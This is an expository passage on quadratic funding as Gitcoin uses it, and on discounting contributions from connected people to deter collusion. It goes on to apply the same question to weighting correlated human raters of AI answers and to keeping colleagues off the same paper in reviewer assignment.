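Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, has used discounts for connected people to distribute real money. It originally divided subsidies by quadratic funding, which sets a project's funding at

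(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²,

where each c is one person's contribution. One person who gives $100 produces $100 of funding, but a hundred people who give $1 each produce $10,000, before Gitcoin scales the subsidies to the money available. This rewards broad support, but also makes extra accounts valuable. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), which proposed such a system, names collusion and fraud as its central vulnerabilities.

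Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) show in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that sincere people can cause the same problem. In their example, one project benefits two people and another benefits one person with many friends. The friends gain nothing but donate out of sympathy. As their number grows, the second project takes the entire subsidy, although the first would do more good. Six of the eight people they interviewed about running funding rounds said the system favoured the most popular projects too much.

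Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, proposed rules that take connections between contributors into account. Gitcoin adopted one of them and has since used it to distribute more than $4 million. In the discussion of *How Much Does Plural QF Reduce Collusion Compared to Normal QF?* by tkgshn, one of the designers explains that when the rule compares a contributor with a group, it counts the contribution in full if the two have no connection. If they have even a slight connection, it counts only the square root, so $100 becomes $10. The designer recommends experimenting with the size of this reduction.

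Such a discount treats someone with one acquaintance in a group almost like a full member. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* describes a tension between deterring collusion and building communities, and says the best approach depends on the setting. In a small town where everybody knows everybody, nearly all residents would count as connected.

The same discount could leave a small community of raters with almost no influence. In the earlier example, ten native speakers of a regional language each rated an answer +1, a contractor rated it −100, and the regularized median was +0.9. If the ten speakers' ratings have a correlation of 0.9 and the developer weights them by the formula above, they count as 1.1 raters. The contractor then nearly cancels them out, and the score falls to 0.01.

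The formula is valid for shared errors, but the speakers agree because they know which form of address is correct. Ratings look the same whether raters share an error or share knowledge, so the developer needs to know the right answer or have other evidence to tell which it is.

It is therefore probably safer to link raters by who they are, using details such as a shared payment account, than by how they vote. Developers can also use this information without reducing anyone's weight. Jecmen and colleagues' algorithm can keep reviewers from the same institution off the same paper, so that two colleagues can't outvote the third reviewer. The best assignment is computationally hard to find if organisers can set a separate limit for every pair of reviewers, but it can be found efficiently if they divide all reviewers into groups and keep members of the same group apart. On the 2018 conference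 data, this rule did not noticeably lower match quality.

A developer could separate connected raters in the same way and still count each of them in full. This wouldn't work for the regional language, since only members of one community can judge the answers. There, the developer could check that the ten speakers are different people and give each of them one capped vote. That would rule out fake accounts, though the ten could still have agreed on their answers in advance.
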